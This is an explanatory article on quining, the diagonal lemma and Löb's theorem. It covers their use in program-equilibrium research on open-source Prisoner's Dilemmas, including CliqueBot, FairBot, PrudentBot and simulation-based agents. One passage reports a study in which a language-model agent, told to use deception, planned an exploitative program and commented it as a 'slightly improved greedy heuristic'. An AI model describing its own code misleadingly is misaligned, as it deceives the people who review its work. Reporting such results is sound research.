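# Quining and the diagonal lemma in AI alignment theory

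## How a program or a sentence can refer to itself

Quining is any construction that gives a program or a formula access to its own text. The name comes from the quine, a program that outputs its own source code without reading it from outside. The counterpart in mathematical logic is the diagonal lemma, which produces sentences about whole numbers that are in effect claims about themselves. In the 2010s, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend, used these older ideas to define idealised agents that reason about themselves, their copies and the successors they might build. Much of this work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Many MIRI papers cite a 1955 theorem of logic. In a technical note announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire explained that they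 cite it because it is a basic case of what happens when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

Even a game as simple as a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs calls for this kind of self-reference. Each program either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. Defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other program does, so players who know nothing of each other's reasoning have every reason to defect, and each gets 0 when both could have had 2.

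Now let each program read the other's source code before it moves. An author might submit the rule "cooperate if your code equals mine, otherwise defect", which the later literature calls CliqueBot, and two copies of it would collect 2 each. But to apply the rule, the program needs its own text. Pasting that text into the comparison doesn't work, because each paste makes the program longer than the text that was pasted.

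### A template and its quotation

Philosophers had met the same regress in the liar paradox. "This sentence is false" seems to be true if and only if it is false. Some replied that the phrase "this sentence" refers to nothing, since nobody can replace it with the sentence it is supposed to stand for. The replacement gives "'This sentence is false' is false", which is about the shorter sentence inside it. Quine (1976), in *The Ways of Paradox*, an essay that began as a lecture in 1961, answered with a sentence that has no "this" in it. Its best-known wording is:

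> "Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation.

(Quine's own version has "appended to its own quotation".) The sentence describes the text you get by taking a certain seven-word phrase and putting the same phrase, in quotation marks, in front of it. That text is the sentence itself, so the sentence is about itself, although no word in it names the whole.

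Douglas Hofstadter coined "quine" in Quine's honour in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Programs of this kind were older than the word; Hamish Dewar, a lecturer at the University of Edinburgh, wrote one in the 1960s. Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016), in *Löb's Theorem*, give a short one in Python, after setting aside two cheap solutions (the empty program, which outputs nothing, and a program that opens its own file and prints it):

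```python
T = 'T = %s\nprint(T %% repr(T))'
print(T % repr(T))
```

The first line stores a template string, T, which is a copy of the whole program with a gap, `%s`, where the template itself should be. (Python writes a plain percent sign inside a template as `%%`.) In the second line, `repr(T)` produces the quotation of T, which is the same string inside quotation marks, with its line break written as `\n`. The operator `%` then puts this quotation into the gap. The program therefore prints its own source: "T = ", then the quoted template, then the line `print(T % repr(T))`.

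A program can reproduce its own text without an infinite regress because it contains only part of that text and a rule for computing the rest. It uses the stored part twice, once as text to copy and once as text to quote.

Nothing obliges a program to print the result. It can just as well store its text in a variable and use it, which is all that the player in the Prisoner's Dilemma needed:

```python
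T = 'T = %s\ndef play(opponent):\n    me = T %% repr(T)\n    return "C" if opponent == me else "D"'
def play(opponent):
    me = T % repr(T)
    return "C" if opponent == me else "D"
```

Here `me` holds the exact source of the program that is running, and the comparison goes through.

Stephen Kleene had proved the general fact in 1938. Write run(p, y) for the output of program p on input y. Kleene's recursion theorem is that for every computable function Q(x, y) there is a program p such that, for all y,

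run(p, y) = Q(p, y).

In other words, for any computation that takes a program text and an input, there is a program that performs it on its own text and that input. If Q(x, y) = x, this program is a quine. If Q(x, y) = "C if x = y, otherwise D", it is the player above.

The proof is the Python trick over again. Let d(x) be the text of a program that, on input y, runs program x on the pair (x, y). Producing d(x) from x takes only text editing, so a computer can do it. Let n be a program that takes x and y and computes Q(d(x), y), and let p be d(n). Then

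run(p, y) = run(n, n, y) = Q(d(n), y) = Q(p, y).

The program n is the template, and d gives n its own text as input. This theorem lets an author write a program's name inside that program's own definition without spelling out the self-reference construction.

### The same step in arithmetic

Sentences of arithmetic are about numbers, so they can refer to a sentence only through a number that stands for it. Gödel numbering, which Kurt Gödel introduced in 1931, assigns a whole number to every formula and every proof, much as a computer stores a text file as one long binary number. The notation ⌜A⌝ means the number of the formula A. Operations on text then become calculations, and the question of whether one string is a correct proof of another becomes a question of arithmetic. The axioms throughout are those of Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers that is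 strong enough to reason about programs and proofs. "PA ⊢ A" means that PA proves A.

In arithmetic, the counterpart of filling a template with its own quotation is taking a formula with one free variable and replacing the variable with the numeral for the formula's own number. For example, if "x is even" has the number 5000, the result is "5000 is even". The function diag takes the formula's number to the number of the resulting sentence. Because this operation is mechanical, PA can express it with a formula Diag(x, y) that holds exactly when y = diag(x). For each particular x, PA can also prove which y satisfies the formula and that no other y does.

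The diagonal lemma is that for every formula A(x) there is a sentence D such that PA ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝). For any property that arithmetic can express, then, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that it has that property itself. With diag in hand, the derivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* comes down to six lines:

1. Let B(x) be the formula ∃y [Diag(x, y) ∧ A(y)]. It means "the result of applying formula number x to its own number has property A".
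2. Let k = ⌜B(x)⌝.
3. Let D be the sentence B(k), which is ∃y [Diag(k, y) ∧ A(y)].
4. PA ⊢ ∀y [Diag(k, y) ↔ y = ⌜D⌝].
5. PA ⊢ D ↔ ∃y [y = ⌜D⌝ ∧ A(y)], from lines 3 and 4.
6. PA ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

Line 4 is the key step. By definition, diag(k) is the number of the sentence we get by substituting k into formula number k. Formula number k is B(x), so that sentence is B(k), which is D.

D does not contain its own number. In the usual coding schemes it could not, since a number n is never the code of a formula into which someone has already written the numeral for n. D contains k, the number of its template, together with a description of how to get from k to ⌜D⌝. The parallel with Quine's sentence and the Python program is close enough to set out part by part:

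| | Quine's sentence | Python quine | Diagonal lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | the phrase "yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" | the string `T`, with the gap `%s` | the formula B(x), with the variable x |
| Its quotation | the phrase in quotation marks | `repr(T)` | the numeral for k |
| Filling step | put the quotation in front of the phrase | `T % repr(T)` | replace x with k |
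| Result | the whole sentence | the whole program | the sentence D |
| Use of the result | calling it false | printing it | attributing property A to it |

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses "quining" informally for both the recursion theorem and the diagonal lemma, and alignment writers have largely continued to do so.

The proof is only six lines long, and many logicians find its shortness unsatisfying. Serény's *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox* collects their complaints, including that the proof "has the aura of a magician's trick". The paradox in the title comes from Kurt Grelling, who in 1908 divided adjectives into those that are true of themselves ("short" is short) and those that are not ("long" is not long), and asked which kind "not true of itself" is. The question applies a predicate to its own name.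 Diag does the same, which makes the choice of B(x) seem less arbitrary.

### Löb's theorem

The property that matters most for reasoning agents is provability. "There is a number that codes a PA-proof of φ" is itself a sentence of arithmetic, abbreviated □φ. The symbols ⊢ and □ are easy to confuse. The mathematician Andrew Critch explains in *Löb's Lemma* that people use ⊢ to talk about PA from outside, while □ abbreviates a formula inside PA about a numerically coded copy of PA. If ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then ¬□⊥ is the sentence "PA is consistent", and PA+1 is PA with that sentence as an extra axiom.

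Gödel applied the diagonal step to unprovability and got a sentence G with PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, it would also prove □G, and so contradict itself. So if PA is consistent it does not prove G, and G, which amounts to the claim that there is no such proof, is true. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H with PA ⊢ H ↔ □H. H might be provable and therefore true, or unprovable and therefore false, and neither option looks incoherent. Martin Löb settled the matter three years later with a more general result:

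**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

Henkin's H is provable, since □H → H is half of the equivalence that defines it. More generally, everything PA proves about the natural numbers is true, so □φ → φ is true for every φ. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, PA proves this implication only in the trivial case where it already proves φ.

The proof needs three facts about □, all of which hold for PA:

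- (a) If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A. A proof is a finite object, and PA can check it.
- (b) PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Proofs of A → B and of A combine into a proof of B.
- (c) PA ⊢ □A → □□A. This is fact (a) again, now as a theorem of PA.

Suppose that PA ⊢ □φ → φ. Apply the diagonal lemma to the property "if x is provable, then φ". It yields a sentence L, roughly "if this sentence is provable, then φ". PA proves each of the following:

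1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), from 1 by (a) and (b).
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), from 2 by (b).
4. □L → □□L, by (c).
5. □L → □φ, from 3 and 4.
6. □L → φ, from 5 and the supposition.
7. L, from 6 and 1.
8. □L, from 7 by (a).
9. φ, from 6 and 8.

The proof first uses the assumption at line 6. Because the first five lines hold for any φ, Critch recommends treating them as a separate lemma. The converse, □φ → □L, also holds. L is therefore provable exactly when φ is, and it has almost no content beyond φ.

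Löb's proof may look suspect because almost the same steps produce Curry's paradox. Take the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If we suppose it is true, it follows that Santa Claus exists. This establishes the conditional, which is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true and Santa Claus exists. Graham Priest discusses the paradox alongside Löb's proof in Inference (2021). If truth replaces provability, the step from "L is true" to L needs no assumption, and the argument can prove anything. With provability, the theorem has to assume the corresponding step, and it does so only for the one sentence φ. The usual explanation, following Alfred Tarski, is that a language of this kind can define its own provability but not its own truth, so L can be expressed in arithmetic but the Santa Claus sentence cannot.

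Priest objects that every instance of □φ → φ is true, and that a good axiom system for arithmetic ought to capture the truths of arithmetic. Some systems do prove every instance. They are inconsistent, but they use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Löb's proof fails in them because modus ponens (the step from A and A → B to B) is no longer valid. These are serious drawbacks for an agent that is supposed to act on its conclusions, and Barasz and colleagues work with ordinary classical logic.

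Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem by substituting ⊥ for φ. The implication □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥, the claim that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves that claim, then it proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. PA+1 trivially proves that PA is consistent, but by the same argument, PA+1 does not prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Proving the consistency of PA+1 requires PA+2, proving the consistency of PA+2 requires PA+3, and so on.

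### What the theorem means for an agent

Consider an agent that searches for PA-proofs about its own behaviour and is programmed to cooperate if there is a proof that it cooperates. Assume for now that the search has no time limit. Let φ be the sentence "this agent cooperates". PA can prove □φ → φ from the agent's code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves φ. The agent finds the proof and cooperates. The sentence L lets PA prove φ in a finite number of steps, without an infinite regress in which the agent looks for a proof that it will find a proof, and so on.

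Critch (2022), in *A Quinean proof of Löb's theorem, for an easier cartoon guide*, explains the theorem in terms of prophecies: if reasoners believe that believing a prophecy would make it come true, they will believe it. This reading works as long as "believe" means "prove". A hunch that a claim would fulfil itself is not enough, because the theorem requires a proof that the claim is true if it is provable. This is how FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, achieves mutual cooperation with its own copies.

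Löb's theorem also implies that a consistent agent cannot prove, in its own system, the natural general principle that whatever it proves is true. In symbols, the principle is □φ → φ for every φ. If the agent could prove every instance of it, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every φ, including contradictions.

The restriction applies even to simple cases. Barasz and colleagues give the example of a program that always defects. PA easily proves that this program defects, but it cannot prove that PA has no proof that the program cooperates, since that would amount to proving PA consistent. PA+1 can prove this, and Barasz and colleagues call the distinction essential to the agents they go on to build. In *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2008), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had already pointed out that an AI that rewrites itself may be unable to trust the assertions of a proof system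 just like its own. Later work calls this wider difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

The proof of Löb's theorem is hard to remember, and people usually have trouble with the sentence L. Two projects have tried to rebuild the proof on quines. Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein work in a setting where propositions are types and proofs are programs. A proof of □X → X is then an interpreter that takes the code of a program of type X and returns the program's value. They write L in the style of the Python quine above, as a template that receives its own quotation, and then formalise the theorem in Agda, a programming language that checks proofs. A twelve-line version shows that adding the theorem to a simple language is consistent. A version of about a hundred lines derives the theorem from the assumption that quines exist, and another assumes only an operation that adds one level of quotation. They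 also try the Santa Claus sentence, replacing the provability operator with an evaluator. The evaluator has to evaluate itself before it can return anything, so it runs forever, which illustrates why self-reference works for provability and fails for truth.

Their construction still uses L. Critch wanted to avoid L because people rarely meet sentences that refer to themselves but are used to documents that do ("this agreement", "the present report"). He proposed making the whole proof refer to itself, which *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) states as an open problem. The proof would begin with the statement that it is itself a proof of C. This gives □C, and C then follows from the assumption □C → C. Critch maintains that self-referential proofs of this form exist, but the construction he points to relies on Löb's theorem. The open problem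 is to construct one without it.

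## Cooperation by comparing or simulating source code

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that can read its opponent's source code can sustain cooperation by comparing that code with its own, or by running the opponent and copying its move. Both methods are simpler than searching for proofs about the opponent.

### Program equilibrium

Caspar Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces CliqueBot, a program that recognises copies of itself, to R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Tennenholtz (2004) built a general concept around it in *Program Equilibrium*, starting from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

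Take any game with n players. Each player i submits a program pᵢ, which receives the text of all the other programs and outputs an action, or a probability for each action. Write Uᵢ(p₁, …, pₙ) for player i's expected payoff when these programs play. The programs form a program equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative program p′,

Uᵢ(p₁, …, p′, …, pₙ) ≤ Uᵢ(p₁, …, pᵢ, …, pₙ).

In a program equilibrium, no player gains by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of actions. The definition only makes sense if every program halts, so Tennenholtz allows only programs without loops.

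CliqueBot is very short if the rules of the game supply each program with its own text, which saves the quining:

```python
def play(me, opponent):
    return "C" if opponent == me else "D"
```

Two copies of CliqueBot are in equilibrium. If one author submits anything else, the texts no longer match and the remaining CliqueBot defects. The new program then earns 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating, instead of the 2 a copy would have earned.

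Tennenholtz extended this to all finite games. His result is a folk theorem, the name game theorists give to a family of results that were originally about repeated games. It has two conditions. The payoffs must be feasible, meaning that the players can produce them by each choosing actions with some fixed probabilities, independently of one another. They must also be individually rational, meaning that each player i gets at least

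vᵢ = min (over the others' strategies) max (over i's actions) uᵢ,

where uᵢ is i's payoff in the original game. This is the most that player i can secure when everyone else tries to keep i's payoff down. A program equilibrium with given payoffs exists if and only if the payoffs meet both conditions.

To prove this, Tennenholtz has all players submit the same program. Its text contains each player's intended strategy and, for each player i, the strategies the others can use to hold i down to vᵢ. The program compares the other players' texts with its own. If they all match, it plays its player's intended strategy. If player i's text differs, it plays its player's strategy for punishing i, who then gets at most vᵢ.

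In the Prisoner's Dilemma vᵢ is 0, since an opponent can always defect. The theorem therefore covers mutual cooperation, mutual defection and some very lopsided outcomes. For example, if one player always cooperates and the other does so half the time, they earn 0.5 and 2.5 respectively, and some pair of programs makes this an equilibrium. So access to source code makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to settle on it. Kalai and colleagues proved a version for conditional commitments in general, which circulated in 2007 as *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* and was published in 2010. Their version also covers correlated play, in which the players' random choices can depend on each other.

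The weakness of all these constructions is that they compare text. Suppose that a second programmer has the same idea as the author of CliqueBot but picks a different variable name:

```python
def play(mine, opponent):
    return "C" if opponent == mine else "D"
```

When the two versions meet, both defect and each earns 0, whereas two copies of the same version would each earn 2. A more careful program could standardise variable names before comparing, but equivalent code can differ in endless other ways, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike.

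### Simulating the opponent

A natural alternative is to run the opponent's code and copy the result, since what matters to a player is how the opponent behaves. This fails when two such programs play each other. To choose its move, program A runs B against A. That run of B must run A against B, which must run B against A, and so on, so no run ever returns an answer.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ends the regress by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability ε. With ε = 0.05:

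```python
def play(me, opponent):
    if random() < 0.05:
        return "C"
    return run(opponent, me)  # the opponent's move against this program
```

When two copies play, each run has a chance ε = 5% of ending the chain, so the expected length is 1/ε = 20 runs, and fewer than 1% of chains go beyond 100. The last run returns C, and each earlier run copies the result of the run it called, so the copies always cooperate. They still cooperate if a variable is renamed in one of them.

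It remains to check that no other program does better against this one. With the payoffs used here, a player gets 3 if the opponent cooperates and pays 1 for cooperating itself. Consider a rival that cooperates with probability p against the ε-grounded program. The ε-grounded program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the rival earns

3[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

A constant defector (p = 0) earns 3ε, which is 0.15 for ε = 0.05. A constant cooperator (p = 1) earns 2. If ε is at most 2/3, a higher p never lowers the rival's payoff, so 2 is the most any rival can get and the equilibrium holds. Oesterheld states the same bound. Because ε is also the probability of cooperating with a defector, in practice an author would choose a much smaller ε, even though this makes the chains longer.

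The program resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, except that the earlier rounds take place only inside the simulation. Like tit for tat, it cooperates with opponents that would have cooperated anyway, so it earns 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Oesterheld discusses ways to avoid this in AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview. He has also shown that the program cooperates with FairBot, Barasz and colleagues' proof-based program, so programs that use different methods can still cooperate. Simulation also works on opponents that are hard to analyse. It may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but a program that has a copy of the network can run it.

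With three players, the simple version can fail to halt, because a program that simulates both opponents starts two runs instead of one, and each of those can start two more. With ε = 0.05, the chance of halting is only about 5%. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) fixes this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε, and treats the count as its position in an imaginary repeated game. At position 0 it moves immediately. At any later position it simulates all the players at every earlier position, by passing them the sequence with some of its first entries removed, and then responds to the resulting history. Because simulated runs are always at earlier positions, the process halts with probability 1. The number of runs still grows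 very quickly, but most of them are duplicates, so a program that stores its results finishes in reasonable time.

With the shared sequence, these programs can sustain any payoffs above the players' minimum values vᵢ that correlated play can produce. Without it, no programs that use their opponents' code only by running it can achieve the full folk theorem. Cooper and colleagues show this with a game involving three pirates and 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless both others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Tennenholtz's theorem covers the outcome where each gets 10, because no pirate can secure more than 9 against the other two.

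Let t be the latest position that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose the program defects from t onwards. The others can detect this only from position t + 1 or later, since they simulate only positions earlier than their own. To make the defection unprofitable, pirate 2's program must reach t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But then pirate 2 can defect from t + 1 onwards. Deterring that requires pirate 1's program to reach t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of t.

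This problem doesn't arise in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma above. More generally, Cooper and colleagues recover a folk theorem without shared randomness for games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the others do. Exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain in other games is an open question.

### Similarity instead of full code

Real agents rarely see each other's complete code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) replaces the code with a single, possibly noisy number that measures how different the two players' policies are. A trusted mediator might supply the number, or the agents might be able to see that they came from the same code base.

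In the simplest example, each author chooses only a threshold θ, and the program cooperates if the observed difference between the two programs is at most θ. The observed difference is |θ₁ − θ₂| plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both thresholds are 1, the observed difference never exceeds 1 and both programs always cooperate. Suppose one author lowers the threshold to 0.9 to defect occasionally. The real difference is now 0.1, so that author's program cooperates with probability 0.8 and the opponent's with probability 0.9. The author's expected payoff is 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. Lowering the threshold makes the programs less similar, so the opponent's program also cooperates less often, and the author loses more from this than they gain by defecting.

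Their main theorem is that for every individually rational outcome, some measure of difference makes it an equilibrium, so players who see only one number can sustain every outcome they could sustain with full transparency. The proof uses a measure that is 0 for one particular opponent and 1 for all others, which is close to CliqueBot again and makes the result less impressive. A second theorem is more informative about plausible measures. It applies if the game is symmetric and each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, and if the measure is symmetric, lowest for exact copies and uninformative at high values. The best equilibrium then gives both players the same payoff, which rules out the unequal outcomes that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

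Learning to cooperate in this way is harder. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −5. The networks took turns adjusting to each other, each maximising its own payoff. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, because a network gains nothing by cooperating with similar opponents until its opponent does the same. The researchers then pretrained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. With pretraining, 26 of 28 runs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, with an average payoff of about −2.77, though the networks quickly unlearned some of the cooperation from pretraining. Practice against random opponents also may not prepare a network for a skilled opponent that tries to defect.

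In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) found a similar obstacle in a model where each player is a list of continuous parameters, as a neural network is. In the simplest case player i is one number θᵢ and cooperates with probability σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where θⱼ is the opponent's number and σ is the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The coupling γ sets how strongly each player's behaviour depends on the other's parameter. Starting near θ = 0, selfish learning moves towards cooperation if γ exceeds a threshold that depends on the payoffs, which is 1/3 for those used here. Near θ = 0, a small increase in θᵢ raises the opponent's probability of cooperating by γ times as much as it raises player i's own. The opponent's cooperation adds 3 to player i's payoff and player i's own cooperation lowers its payoff by 1, so the increase benefits player i when 3γ > 1.

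In this simple model, however, γ is part of the rules, and a player can't opt out of responding to the other. When Todorov and colleagues let networks also learn the coupling, those that started above the threshold reached high payoffs, but those that started from zero did not reliably learn to cooperate.

In both of these models, authors or training procedures choose policies in advance. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) studies how language models respond to information about their similarity to other players, and its theory covers the choice from the agent's side. An agent considering a change of strategy takes the change as evidence that similar agents will change in the same way. With zero similarity, the resulting concept reduces to Nash equilibrium. In equilibrium, exact copies must play whichever shared strategy is best for all of them.

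### Tournaments and experiments

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the forum LessWrong. Each entrant submitted a function, written in Scheme, that took the opponent's source code as input, and every program played each of the others once. Programs had ten seconds to answer. A program that crashed or ran out of time was scored as a cooperator and its opponent as a defector, so that no program could gain by failing. Mennen banned reading files, so a program needed a quine to get its own source code.

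Twenty-one programs took part. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored the opponent's code and moved at random. The winner, by Margaret Sy, was more likely to defect than cooperate. The ranking was partly due to luck. When a reader reran the tournament 100 times, Sy's program came third on average, behind one that in practice always defected. But the random programs showed a weakness of simulation, since an opponent's actual move can differ from its move in a single simulation.

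Other failures were more mundane. One entrant's program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used `eval`, the Scheme command for running text as code and the usual way to simulate another program. Another entrant noticed that a program cooperated with constant defectors and defected against itself, but left it unchanged. One commenter thought that the people who tried hardest had prepared for equally sophisticated opponents and neglected the simple ones. In equilibrium, a program is a best reply to its intended partner, but that doesn't guarantee it will do well against a field of random and broken programs.

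In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs. They first gave models the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct when the researchers hid the class names and 84% when they scrambled nearly all the names in the code. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict, as in Mennen's tournament.

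Next, agents based on the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Coin Game, where players on a grid can collect their own coins or take their opponent's. The agents played ten matches, and after each one they could read the opponent's code and rewrite their own. Some had instructions only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to use deception where it helped. All three types generally scored highest against cooperative agents, which the other two types moderately exploited. The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. One deceptive agent planned a program that would simulate the opponent's next move and pick the best reply, with comments describing it as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic".

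Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types would spread if higher-scoring ones became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. These results are only weak evidence about program equilibrium, because repeated play lets agents reward and punish each other without reading any code. The programs inspected their opponents' code much less after the first match, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on variants of tit for tat.

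In an experiment closer to the theory, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, using tools such as keyword searches on the opponent's code. In each of ten runs, two independently written programs played 20 rounds, and they cooperated in 85.5% of all moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Separately written CliqueBots would almost certainly have defected in every round. But the prompt also recommended cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat, so it is unclear how much of the cooperation came from comparing code.

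## Cooperation by proving what the other program will do

CliqueBot defects even against programs that differ from it only by a variable name, and programs that simulate each other need some randomness to halt. A program can instead try to prove what its opponent's code will do, without comparing that code to its own or running it.

### FairBot

Vladimir Slepnev had the idea for FairBot, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. In an unpublished draft, he proved what two FairBots do when they meet. Barasz and colleagues published his proof with his permission.

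To write FairBot in arithmetic, treat each program as a formula with one free variable, so that X(Y) is the sentence "X cooperates with Y", where Y enters as the number of its formula. FairBot (FB) then has to satisfy, for every program X,

FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

FB appears on both sides of its definition, so we need the diagonal lemma's construction. Let B(z, x) be the formula "PA proves that program x cooperates with the program you get by putting the number z into formula number z". Let k be the number of B, and let FB(x) be B(k, x). Putting k into formula number k gives B(k, x), which is FairBot.

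FairBot is unexploitable. If it cooperates with X, then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and what PA proves about the natural numbers is true.

Now let two people write FairBots independently. Let A be the sentence "FB₁ cooperates with FB₂" and B the sentence "FB₂ cooperates with FB₁". PA proves each of the following:

1. □B → A, from the code of FB₁.
2. □A → B, from the code of FB₂.
3. □(A ∧ B) → □A ∧ □B, since a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
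4. □(A ∧ B) → A ∧ B, from 1, 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B, from 4 by Löb's theorem.

So both cooperate. FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation but has no matching rule for proofs of defection. This is why the programs don't both defect, though at first it looks just as coherent for each to defect because the other does.

The argument doesn't require the FairBots to have matching source code, so they can be written in different programming languages. They can even use different axioms, as long as both sets include a common system strong enough for the five steps. In an extreme example from Barasz and colleagues, a FairBot that uses PA+1 cooperates with one that uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent.

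### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so earns 2 when it could have earned 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a real fault. They give the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out, which would spread the virus. The virus could mutate into something far worse, but it almost certainly won't, whatever the person does. This can be modeled as a Prisoner's Dilemma against a CooperateBot, but nobody feels obliged to spread the virus in return for its not mutating.

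Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates with X if and only if

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second check, so PrudentBot defects against it.

The second check needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only because there is no PA-proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, so it cannot prove that FairBot defects here, but PA+1 can prove both. If PrudentBot ran both checks in PA, it would defect against its own copies. When it runs the second check in PA+1, its copies pass, and the Löbian argument above gives mutual cooperation with them and with FairBot.

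PrudentBot needs a test opponent, a third program against which it checks how its opponent behaves. Suppose an agent instead considers only what PA proves about the opponent's behaviour towards the agent itself. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates back. The agent then can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it has to cooperate with CooperateBot too.

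Oesterheld had to adjust PrudentBot for opponents that randomise, because the ε-grounded simulator from the previous section cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. His version only requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, then this PrudentBot, FairBot and the simulator all cooperate with one another.

### Calculating the outcome

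FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, meaning that their actions depend only on which statements about the opponent's behaviour are provable. More exactly, each modal agent has a defining formula, built from □ and the usual logical connectives. This formula can mention how the opponent acts towards the agent and towards a fixed list of simpler modal agents, but only inside a □. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it can treat two opponents differently even when PA proves that they always behave alike.

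An ordinary computer can work out what two modal agents do, although the agents themselves search through infinitely many proofs. It evaluates their formulas at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, where □φ holds at a level if φ holds at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □ statement holds there, as it would if PA were inconsistent. Each agent takes the action on which its sequence of results settles.

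| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

In the first row, FairBot cooperates at each level if its copy cooperates at all lower levels. It starts with C, so it cooperates at every level.

In the last row, PrudentBot's first check always passes, because CooperateBot cooperates at every level. The second check is □(PA is consistent → CooperateBot defects against DefectBot). "PA is consistent" is ¬□⊥, which is false at level 0 and true from level 1 onwards. CooperateBot never defects, so the statement in brackets holds only at level 0, where its premise is false. The check therefore passes at level 0, which has no lower levels, and at level 1, where the only lower level is 0. It fails from level 2 onwards, so PrudentBot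 defects.

The middle row also shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. PA proves exactly those statements of this kind that hold at every level, and PA+1 proves exactly those that hold from level 1 onwards. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" fails only at level 0, so PA+1 proves it but PA does not.

### No modal agent is best against everyone

PrudentBot improves on FairBot, but Barasz and colleagues found no sensible definition under which any modal agent is optimal. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Restricting the contest to modal agents doesn't solve this, because if two modal agents ever act differently towards some modal opponent, another modal opponent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot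 and defects against PrudentBot.

Opponents that are slow to cooperate are also a problem. Barasz and colleagues define a series of increasingly slow FairBots, each reasoning in a stronger system than the last. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot cooperates with none of the FairBots past some point in the series.

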